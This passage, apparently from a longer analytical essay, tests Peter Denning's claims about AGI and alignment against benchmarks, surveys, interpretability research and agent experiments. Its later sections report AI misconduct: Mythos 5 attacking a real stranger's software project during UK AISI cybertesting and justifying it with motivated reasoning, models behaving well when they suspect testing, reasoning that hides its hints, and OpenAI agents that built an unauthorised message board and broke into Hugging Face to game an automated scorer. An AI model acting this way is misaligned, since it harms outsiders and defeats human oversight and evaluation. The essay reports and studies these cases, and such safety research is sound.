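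Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs, which is where Denning expects machines to do worst. By contrast, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, report that the best model scored 12 per cent on their benchmark of specialist fields such as chip design, law and biology. They designed the benchmark to be difficult, so the score is hard to compare with what a typical specialist does in a working week.

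"Low-intelligence" is a poor description of systems with this record. They are better than nearly everyone at some demanding tasks and worse than a competent employee at others that look easier. If Denning replies that proving theorems without understanding them is not intelligence, then the label is no help in predicting which jobs the machines will do badly.

### Physicists, language models and a fringe paper

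Harry Collins, who counts knowledge held by social groups as one type of tacit knowledge, gives a more specific account of what LLMs lack. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) begins with his study of physicists who work on detecting gravitational waves. Collins sent a small group of them a physics professor's paper attacking their main method and asked whether they would follow it up. One called it professionally done, but they all chose to ignore it.

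Collins drew up eight reasons from the physicists' answers and his own knowledge of the field. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, who had little record of scientific achievement. The journal and the paper mostly cited the same few people. The style seemed wrong, and the paper looked like a typical attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking with one another in small, closed groups. LLMs have no access to those conversations, so they must rely on what eventually reaches print.

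Collins and Thorne did not give the fringe paper to any LLM, so that half of the comparison rests on an argument about how LLMs acquire information. A weakness of this argument is that a system that can search the literature could look up at least three of the eight reasons: the author's record, the journal's standing and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne concede that an LLM might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources, but they answer that judging ideas by how often they appear in print would rule out anything new. However, the physicists also applied a rule that usually rejects unfamiliar work, and some said they knew they might be missing an Einstein.

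Collins and Thorne asked LLMs two other questions in April 2025. The first was whether vaccines cause autism, and every model they tried answered no. They intend to keep asking it to see whether political pressure on American science changes the answers.

The second was a variation on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on a game show. A car is in one of three boxes and there are goats in the other two. The contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where everything is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. With no petrol and little food, a survivor might well prefer a goat and should therefore stay with box A, which has a two-thirds chance of containing one.

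Collins and Thorne tried 20 LLMs, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude, Grok 3 and DeepSeek R1. All 20 advised switching, and none mentioned that the goat might now be worth more than the car. Collins and Thorne also collected answers from 14 people but discarded four, two because they gave no explanation and two because they disputed the original puzzle. The remaining ten all mentioned that a goat might be the better prize.

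This striking contrast comes from an uneven comparison. Collins and Thorne explained the standard puzzle and its solution to the people before asking them the new question. Someone who has just heard the solution will naturally wonder why the apocalypse is there. The LLMs got the new question without that explanation. One of the people's discarded replies was a bare "yes", the same answer the LLMs gave.

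Newer models may well answer differently, as Collins and Thorne expect. A 2023 version of ChatGPT failed a variation in which the boxes had glass doors, so that the contestant could see the car, but later versions passed. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online in the meantime, or because developers had corrected the answer by hand, and not because the model's reasoning had improved.

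This explanation is hard to test, because any later success can be put down to someone having written about the problem first. It also doesn't fit well with a case in Collins and Thorne's own paper. Collins made up another version of the puzzle in which the doors were opaque but the goats left droppings on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that they don't know how. New puzzles of the same kind are a fairer test than old ones. Later models' results on the impossible plans that Wu and colleagues wrote in 2026 suggest that the weakness persists, though not on every question.

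The mathematical results are a bigger problem for Collins and Thorne. They write that LLMs fail as soon as a question has not been discussed in writing, and that LLMs have reached doctoral level at searching the literature but not at original thought. About a month after the journal published this, an OpenAI model solved a problem whose answer nobody had written down. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines can contribute to what they call hypernormal sciences, where everyone agrees on the rules and progress means solving set puzzles. Mathematics partly fits that description, since mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof but much less on which ideas are worth trying.

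### Thirteen kinds of failure

In June 2026, Collins, Simon Thorne, Paul Newbury and Rob Evans published *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge*, which classifies the ways LLMs go wrong. They attribute the failures mainly to where LLMs get their information, and sort 13 problems into three groups. Three problems are failures of reflexivity, meaning that the LLM does not assess how good its own grounds are. Four concern how LLMs interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. They give an example of each problem and invite additions.

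Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026) summarises their explanation, which builds on Collins's earlier point about primary socialisation. Children acquire a moral compass and a "classroom sensibility", a feel for when evidence is good enough and when to admit ignorance. LLMs instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a basis for it.

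The classification is useful for knowing which failures to watch for. But one example of each failure shows only that it can happen, not how often or why. The response imperative also has a simpler possible cause. If a training exercise gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the model's score and never lower it. Developers can change that scoring without giving the model anything like a childhood.

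### Whether missing tacit knowledge explains the gap

At least three things could explain why models do better at proofs than at Epoch's work. They may lack tacit knowledge, have had too little practice with useful feedback, or make small mistakes that accumulate when nothing catches them.

Unreliability alone does not explain the pattern. Small errors add up over a long task, as they do in a robot's chores, but the Riemann proof has far more steps than a short research article. Length seems to be a problem mainly when errors go unnoticed, so the explanation still depends on checking.

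Some of the failures at Epoch have little to do with tacit knowledge. When a model settles for its first attempt, for example, the knowledge it lacks is easy to put into words. The models' failure to pick out the most important finding fits Denning's case better, because people learn what their colleagues and readers will find important largely by working with them, and would struggle to write down a complete rule. The models' preference for their own work over better human work also fits his case. A model that cannot recognise the better of two drafts also gains little from writing several.

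Tacit knowledge is one cause of poor feedback. Nobody can write a program to score research articles, partly because nobody can fully state what makes one good. Experienced editors can still recognise a good article, and a model can learn from their verdicts much as the perceptron learned from the baker's. Those verdicts take time and money to collect, and editors disagree with one another, so on this view tacit standards make learning harder but not impossible.

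The view that feedback is the main problem seems to fit the evidence better than Denning's account, but nobody has tested the two against each other. Researchers could do so by giving models thousands of expert verdicts on a kind of work the models do badly, then testing them on new examples judged by different experts. If Denning is right, the models should stop improving well below the experts' level, but if feedback is the main problem, they should keep getting closer to it. Giving a model access to months of a team's meetings would test Collins's version in a similar way.

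### Surveys and forecasts

The survey that most supports Denning comes from a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The panel asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76 per cent said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Because the question was about the approaches of the time, someone who expects AGI from a new method, as LeCun and Sutton do, would give the same answer as someone who thinks AGI is impossible. The survey also came before all the results described above.

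The answers to such surveys depend heavily on wording. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The two questions are nearly equivalent, so at least one of the answers must be badly wrong.

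Recent forecasts by individuals also differ partly because they concern different things. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. By this he means an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people typically can. The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would lead to AI better than any human expert before 2029. Legg's forecast and Erdil's 2040 date are compatible, because an AI might match a typical person at thinking years before machines took over all work.

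Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which agrees with the record in mathematics and at Epoch. Denning's case requires that chasm to be permanent, but they don't conclude that it is.

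Forecasters have a poor recent record on AI at expert work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that in July users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that just before Alpöge released one they expected it around 2035. Some of them had probably not updated their forecasts for a while, but hardly anyone expected a proof in 2026. One surprise does not mean that forecasters always underestimate the pace of progress, and this one involved a problem with a checkable answer, the kind of work in which AI has advanced fastest.

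Expert opinion can show whether a view is common in the field, and the AAAI survey suggests that many researchers shared Denning's doubts about scaling. It can also give a rough idea of how long something might take. It cannot establish that AGI is impossible, because even a large majority of experts may not have thought of the method that works. Landgrebe and Smith's appeal to the opinions of eminent physicists has the same problem. An optimistic forecast cannot show that AGI is possible either, although a machine that did everything a person can do would prove it.

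The forecasts do not show how many people agree with Denning, because they do not separate a late arrival from no arrival at all. Legg's estimate leaves a 35 per cent chance that Minimal AGI will not arrive before 2028, and a median of 2040 leaves an even chance that full automation will come after that year or never.

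## Whether people and machines can understand each other well enough for alignment

Denning thinks people and the machines they already have cannot understand each other, so his worry does not depend on when AGI is forecast to arrive. He warns in *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* that reliable alignment may be impossible because machines cannot read unstated context. The problem is worse because people cannot read a neural network. If they could, they might notice a misunderstanding before the machine acted on it.

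Both claims could be partly true without making alignment impossible. A machine that misses unstated context might still ask about it, or obey a limit once someone states it. People might also learn enough about a network to catch its dangerous mistakes without understanding all of it.

### Context and care

Denning and Arquilla make the first claim in their 2022 Communications of the ACM column, *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Following Hubert Dreyfus, they argue that even experts who can state their rules cannot explain how they tell when a rule is relevant. A machine without that ability keeps applying what it learned in one setting after the setting has changed. One of their examples is a road-sign recogniser that mistakes a stop sign with bird droppings on it for a speed limit sign.

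Their main example is the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed an innocent family. They write that an algorithm had tagged the family's car as a likely suicide bomber's, and that the operator doubted this but had no time to check. However, the US Air Force's review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication among the people involved, so the strike poorly illustrates how well people read context.

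Denning and Arquilla's point that a trained network's rules stay fixed was fair for image classifiers. An LLM's weights also stay fixed during use, but its replies vary with its input, which can include the conversation so far, the user's files and a description of the situation. For LLMs, the problem is mostly context that is missing from the input or has no effect on the reply.

Denning and Rousse's 2024 column for Communications of the ACM adds that machines "do not and cannot care", and so lack the sense of what matters that directs a person's attention. If this is right, a machine cannot tell which few of the countless unstated things matter. The book makes the weaker claim that machine intelligence "does not appear to care about us".

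Care can mean a feeling, which no behavioural test can detect, or a steady readiness to give weight to someone's interests, even when this gets in the way of finishing a task. Alignment needs only the second kind, which a conscientious accountant shows by protecting the money of a client they dislike. Researchers can test for it by checking whether a machine changes course when it has evidence that someone would get hurt.

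### What one instruction leaves out

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the example of a user who tells an AI agent, "Delete old documents to free up space." An agent that deletes the largest old files first has followed the instruction and may have destroyed the only copy of someone's thesis. The user left out at least the following:

| What the user did not say | How an agent could find out |
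|---|---|
| Whether "old" refers to when a file was created, changed or last opened | Ask, or choose the most cautious meaning |
| Whether another copy exists | Check the backup service |
| Whether the user is still working on it | Look at recent messages and the calendar |
| Whether other people use it | Check the sharing settings |
| How much space is enough | See what the user was trying to install or save |
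| Whether an old letter has sentimental value | Ask |

Most of this is what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, because the user could answer each question. Very little of it is tacit in the way a violinist's skill is. The hard part is realising that backups matter when the request doesn't mention them, and Denning and Arquilla's point about relevance is a good one here. A new human assistant would probably think of backups but would still have to ask about the letter.

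### Experiments on unstated limits

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter wrote 205 scenarios of this kind, set on a simulated phone, and tested 16 models. An agent passed a scenario only if it met every unstated requirement. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent.

That figure is a poor guide to how often agents go wrong with ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded every scenario that all the leading models passed. They also kept a scenario only if at least one leading model had met all its unstated requirements at least once. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines cannot recognize such requirements at all, though a single pass may be partly luck.

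In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished finishing a task from keeping within its limits. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a folder. One version was complete, and the other six had something vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and connect it to its tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table shows the results for four of the seven versions.

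| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The agents nearly always obeyed limits they were told about. When nobody stated the limits, they finished just as many tasks but broke the limits in almost all of them. The 4.7 per cent figure looks worse than it is, because the agents had no obvious way to guess some of the limits, such as a ban on opening a particular profile. Huang and colleagues did not test people, who might have broken many of the same rules.

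The agents' failure to ask questions is more worrying. In three of the harnesses, they asked for clarification in only about 9 to 11 per cent of runs with incomplete instructions. They were especially unlikely to ask about limits, perhaps because a missing limit, unlike a missing goal, does not stop the work. In the fourth harness, the same models asked in 26.6 per cent of runs. This suggests that how often a model asks is not fixed, and that the ordinary software around it can make a large difference.

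Training also helps. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to judge when a question is worthwhile asked one in response to 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it was right about whether it needed to ask 84 per cent of the time. The instructions were written and mistakes could do no damage, so the result may not carry over to an agent halfway through deleting files.

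People would stop using an agent that asked about everything, so a good assistant learns whose hints are safe to act on. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes an experiment in which models worked with two partners who left things out equally often, but only one was easy to interpret correctly from context. Some models guessed confidently even when asking a question carried little penalty, and others kept questioning the reliable partner. The models identified one partner as easier to follow but wrongly attributed this to the other leaving out more. Interpreting a particular person is close to what Denning means by context, and these models did it badly.

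### When a model had evidence that its target was real

An agent can also have the context it needs and still do the wrong thing. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

In July 2026 AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were switched off. In 122 attempts at two exercises, AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, a figure the software developer Simon Willison quotes from its technical report. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the exercise. The attempt failed and, according to AISI (2026), caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment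 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

The incident at first looked like a misreading of context, because Mythos 5 had described the stranger as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the stranger was real and unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue on a simulated internet. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether continuing was allowed.

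With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of bounds, but even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. It mostly stopped when the researchers also explicitly instructed it not to attack, though it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked under conditions in which they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the stranger was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

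A model's answer to a separate question about harm does not establish what was guiding it during the attack, because the question itself draws attention to harm. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the attacking runs included some written reasoning about harm to real people. In some of the failures, therefore, the model seems not to have considered that harm, while in others it seems to have considered it and found an excuse.

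Mythos 5's excuses were poor. It took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's owner was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be permitted, which assumes its conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the stranger was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so weak reasoning ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect. In separate incidents, Anthropic found a similar bias in how its models treated evidence, as well as recklessness in pursuing a task.

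This changes Denning's explanation more than his conclusion. He expects machines to go wrong because they cannot read the context. Mythos 5 could read it well enough to answer questions correctly, and more context changed its answers but not its actions. Developers could fix a lack of context by supplying more, but a model that finds reasons to disregard the context needs different training. It is also harder to supervise, because its written reasoning makes a harmful action look acceptable.

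The incident supports Denning's remark that machines do not appear to care, at least for this model and in the behavioural sense. It gives less support to the claim that they "cannot" care. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 went as far as attempting to deliver an attack in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Such large differences would be surprising if no machine could give weight to a stranger's interests.

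The low rates have other possible explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, and they may have behaved well for that reason. We can't tell from their behaviour alone whether they did.

### Reading a network from the inside

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, might settle this question. Denning and Arquilla wrote in 2022 that it appeared impossible to tell which of a network's internal connections matter for a given behaviour. This is difficult because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a reader learns very little from a list of active neurons.

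One way around this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into simpler parts. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run an LLM on a large amount of text and record the activity at one layer. For each word or part of a word, this is a long list of numbers, *h*.
2. They train the autoencoder to rebuild each list by adding up patterns from a large dictionary, so that *h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … Each *d* is a pattern of fixed length, called a feature, and each *f* is the amount of it, which is zero or more.
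3. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt list plus a penalty proportional to *f*₁ + *f*₂ + …, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time.
4. Researchers look at the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label.
5. They test the label by turning the feature up or down inside the LLM and observing what changes.

If the list is (3,3) and the dictionary contains the patterns (1,0), (0,1) and (0.71,0.71), the first two patterns can rebuild the list with amounts of 3 each, a total of 6. The third can rebuild it alone with an amount of about 4.2. The third therefore has a smaller penalty, and it may correspond to a single idea that the LLM spreads over both neurons.

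Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature was active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and for pictures of it. When the researchers strengthened it enough, the model responded as if it were the bridge. The dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them.

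Later work traced how features affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method taught in schools, carrying the one. The researchers had uncovered some of what Denning calls machine tacit knowledge, which the model's own explanation did not correctly describe. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

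Interpretability has had some practical success. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with it, failed. The successful teams combined several methods, so it is unclear how much interpretability contributed. Later that year, Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it and found internal patterns linked to the model suspecting that it was being tested. Suppressing them made the model behave somewhat worse in some tests. Evidence of this kind could explain the low attack rates of newer models.

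A less encouraging result came in March 2025, when interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than linear probes, a much simpler method. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, much as the perceptron did with the baker's dough. People can use a probe to detect one thing they already know to look for, but not to learn what else the network's activity represents.

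For their 2026 investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers to questions. They write that they could not have understood the incident without the reasoning, but that it is unclear how to verify that reasoning. A 2025 experiment at Anthropic supports their caution. Researchers put hints in questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about 25 per cent of the time.

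### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some of the best evidence for Denning's second claim comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed everything except numbers from the lists and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy chose the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training.

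Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. When earlier training had made the teacher model misaligned, the student gave misaligned answers to about 10 per cent of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Neither people nor other models could find the trait by inspecting the data.

The baker's perceptron shows how this can happen. Its weights went from (0,0) to (−2,2) as it learned to sort dough. Suppose a second perceptron also starts at (0,0) and trains only on the first one's scores for two bolts, which measure (1,0) and (0,1). The scores are −2 and 2. If each training step moves the weights by a tenth of the error times the measurements, one step on each bolt brings the second perceptron to (−0.2,0.2). It now sorts all four doughs correctly, although it trained only on bolts. Learning to match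 the first perceptron's scores for bolts moved its weights towards the first one's, and it uses those same weights to score everything else.

In a large network, what a weight does depends on the values from which training began. This fits the researchers' finding that traits generally passed only between models with the same starting values. People therefore could not read the trait in the numbers, but they worked out why it was there and when to expect it. Developers can reduce the risk by tracking which model produced their training data. Filtering that data only for objectionable content will not be enough.

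### Difficult, not yet reliable or impossible

These findings could mean that alignment is difficult, not yet reliable, or impossible. It is difficult if people can achieve it with enough effort. It is not yet reliable if methods often work but fail too frequently to depend on when mistakes are serious. It is impossible only if no method could ever make it reliable enough.

The evidence best supports "not yet reliable". Agents kept to stated limits in 98.7 per cent of runs, which is not enough for some purposes. If an agent had that success rate on each of 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.987^100, or about 73 per cent. That might be acceptable for sorting photographs, but not for running a hospital's computers. Agents do worse with unstated limits, and Mythos 5 sometimes broke one that was stated plainly.

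These experiments give no evidence of a permanent barrier. Järviniemi and colleagues found that an explicit ban stopped most attacks, and both training and better software made agents ask more questions. Alfonseca and colleagues made a mathematical argument for impossibility in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). Using reasoning similar to the proof about the halting problem, they concluded that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. But engineers do not have to approve every possible program. They can restrict themselves to systems they can check, or limit what a system can do.

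People also rely on many things they do not fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, because experience had shown what it did. Complete mutual understanding therefore seems too much to require for alignment. But aspirin works the same way inside and outside a trial, while a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Good test results are weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, so it matters more to be able to interpret at least the part of the network that recognises tests.

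## The danger Denning sees in networks of AI agents

The harm unreliable alignment can do depends on what people put machines in charge of, and Denning expects that to be a great deal. In *Three AI Futures*, his September 2025 column for Communications of the ACM, he discusses three forecasts: that people will merge with superintelligent machines, that automation will bring abundance for everyone, and that autonomous AI agents will take over much everyday work. He thinks the first two are unlikely. The third worries him because it could end in an AI automation singularity, with uncaring machines in control.

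### The merger and the utopia

The forecast of a merger comes from Ray Kurzweil, who made the Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor. Kurzweil argues that the performance of information technology has doubled every two years for more than a century. Another twenty years at that rate would multiply performance by about a thousand. He predicts tiny robots in the human bloodstream by the late 2030s and a singularity by 2045. As Denning reads him, Kurzweil first expected machines to replace people, but in a 2024 book he predicted a merger instead.

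Denning questions three of Kurzweil's assumptions: that LLMs can develop into AGI even though they make things up, that another technology will be ready to continue the growth whenever one reaches its limits, and that intelligence is computable. The last assumption, which he considers the most serious, raises the representation problem again. His doubt about continued growth is reasonable, since a long trend can end. His point about made-up answers is weaker, because it is a reason to check what today's LLMs write but little evidence about their successors.

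The forecast of abundance comes from S. M. Sohn's book *The Last AI of Humanity* (2024). Sohn expects automated companies and governments with no human staff to provide food, energy and services at almost no cost, and he thinks this can happen without AGI. The table shows his four levels of automation, with Denning's examples of how far each has already gone.

| Level | What machines are in charge of | Denning's examples |
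|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human business roles, as an AI assistant | Spam filters, autocompletion, Microsoft's Copilot |
| 2 | Machine business roles, as an AI agent | Automated hiring, travel and purchasing; software that monitors workers |
| 3 | A business, as an AI chief executive | Customer service robots |
| 4 | Government, as an AI president or congress | Laws that try to specify every contingency; social credit systems |

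Denning complains that Sohn ignores the risks that criminals or a government could use the machines to oppress everyone else and that free money for all would cause inflation. But he accepts much of Sohn's model, which he calls "a very plausible path to a different singularity", one in which machines subjugate people.

Denning's examples for the lower levels are good. His examples for the upper levels show much less than he suggests, because a company with a chatbot still has human managers, and people write and pass those very long laws.

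### From customer service to subjugation

Denning's main example is automated customer service, which he describes as "mindless, inflexible, and uncaring". He does not set out the mechanism in numbered steps, but his examples suggest this order:

1. A company automates a service to save money and builds its rules into the software.
2. The software allows only certain transactions. Customers whose cases do not fit have no way to ask for an exception.
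3. The company makes its remaining staff hard to reach and then cuts their jobs, so fewer people are left who could make an exception.
4. Other companies and government agencies do the same. Customers can no longer go elsewhere, so they learn to behave as the software requires.
5. Organisations give AI systems control of large networks without human oversight. The systems set their own goals, try to control groups of people, and cut off anyone who does not comply.

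Suppose a thief takes over a customer's phone number, and the bank's chatbot will discuss the account only after sending a code to that number. A clerk with some discretion could check the customer's identity another way. If the bank has no such clerk, the customer is locked out, although nobody at the bank wanted that.

However, the chatbot's inability to care is not the main cause of the problem. Denning himself complains that customers who reach a person get someone who follows a script and does not solve their problem. That person can care but is not allowed to depart from the script. A company could also let an LLM make exceptions, and some customers would probably get better service than they do now. Denning gives no figures on whether automated service has become worse.

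Others find this kind of automation much less alarming. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) lists customer service among the uses of AI that fit the ordinary course of technological development. Its tests for whether this remains true include whether audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years. These tests are also useful for Denning's forecast, because a drift towards subjugation should make people less and less able to correct the systems that harm them.

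The first four steps require only software that does what its owner wants, but the fifth requires machines with goals of their own. Nothing in the earlier steps explains where those goals would come from. Denning treats the steps as one process, but they combine two dangers that need different evidence. Several of the 15 practices he lists as increasing the risk, such as training on copyrighted work, have no obvious connection to either danger.

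### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how people could lose control of institutions without any AI system trying to seize power. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work. Even a government that holds no elections cannot completely ignore the taxpayers, officials and soldiers it needs.

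AI could remove that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can become less responsive to them. Competition would make the change hard to resist, because a company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not. If a government taxed AI profits to pay everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. All this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, so aligning each system would not be enough to prevent it.

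The drift Denning describes resembles the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it has a different cause. They assume that machines will become more competitive than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Denning cannot easily assume this, because he thinks machines will remain inferior at much of what people do. He therefore has to explain why companies with bad automation would not lose their customers to companies that employ people.

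One possible answer, suggested by customer service, is that the company saves on wages while its customers lose time. Denning makes a similar point about office software, which he says often moves work from the service department to the people it serves. This can continue for years if customers cannot easily leave, as with a monopoly or a government agency. His version is therefore most plausible where competition is weak, while the version in *Gradual Disempowerment* depends on strong competition.

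Neither account includes much data. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, but report no results. They note that labour has received about 60 per cent of US national output for more than a century. A large and lasting fall in that share would be evidence for their view.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a well-documented case from government. From 2016 to 2019, the country's welfare agency used software to look for people it had overpaid. The software often took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The agency then demanded money from a person who owed nothing and left them to prove the mistake. A federal judge found in 2021 that the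 government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 430,000 people.

Robodebt used no AI, so it supports Denning's point that unintelligent automation can do great harm. But ministers and officials chose the method and kept it after people warned them about it. Courts, journalists and a royal commission eventually exposed the scheme, and the government repaid the money. The first four steps had mostly happened, but they did not lead to the fifth.

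Such harms are not always easy to reverse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Denning's remarks on ransomware fit this pattern. He says that automation leaves organisations with fewer of the IT specialists they need to rebuild their systems after an attack.

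### The Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence on agents with goals of their own comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

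OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in the test cannot be broken into in the intended way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but on 8 July one of them set up an unauthorised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

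The agents mostly wanted to cheat on the test. They soon worked out how to get the right answers without doing the exercises, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and fail them. They hoped to learn how the scorer worked by breaking into Hugging Face. The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The systems found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

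The scorer did not in fact check how agents had found their answers. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

These agents had only partly "set their own goals", as Denning puts it. OpenAI had given them the exercises, so they did not choose the goal of passing the test. But they took on other goals that nobody had given them, such as making the whole group more capable. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents deliberately risked failing their own exercise to get information that could help the rest. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work together in some situations, which may explain part of this behavior. It made little difference to Hugging Face whether the agents had new goals or had only found a harmful way to pursue the ones they were given.

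The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, much as Mythos 5 did in the UK institute's investigation. A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent continued because its task was impossible and its peers were "doing it". A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did.

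### How groups of agents go wrong

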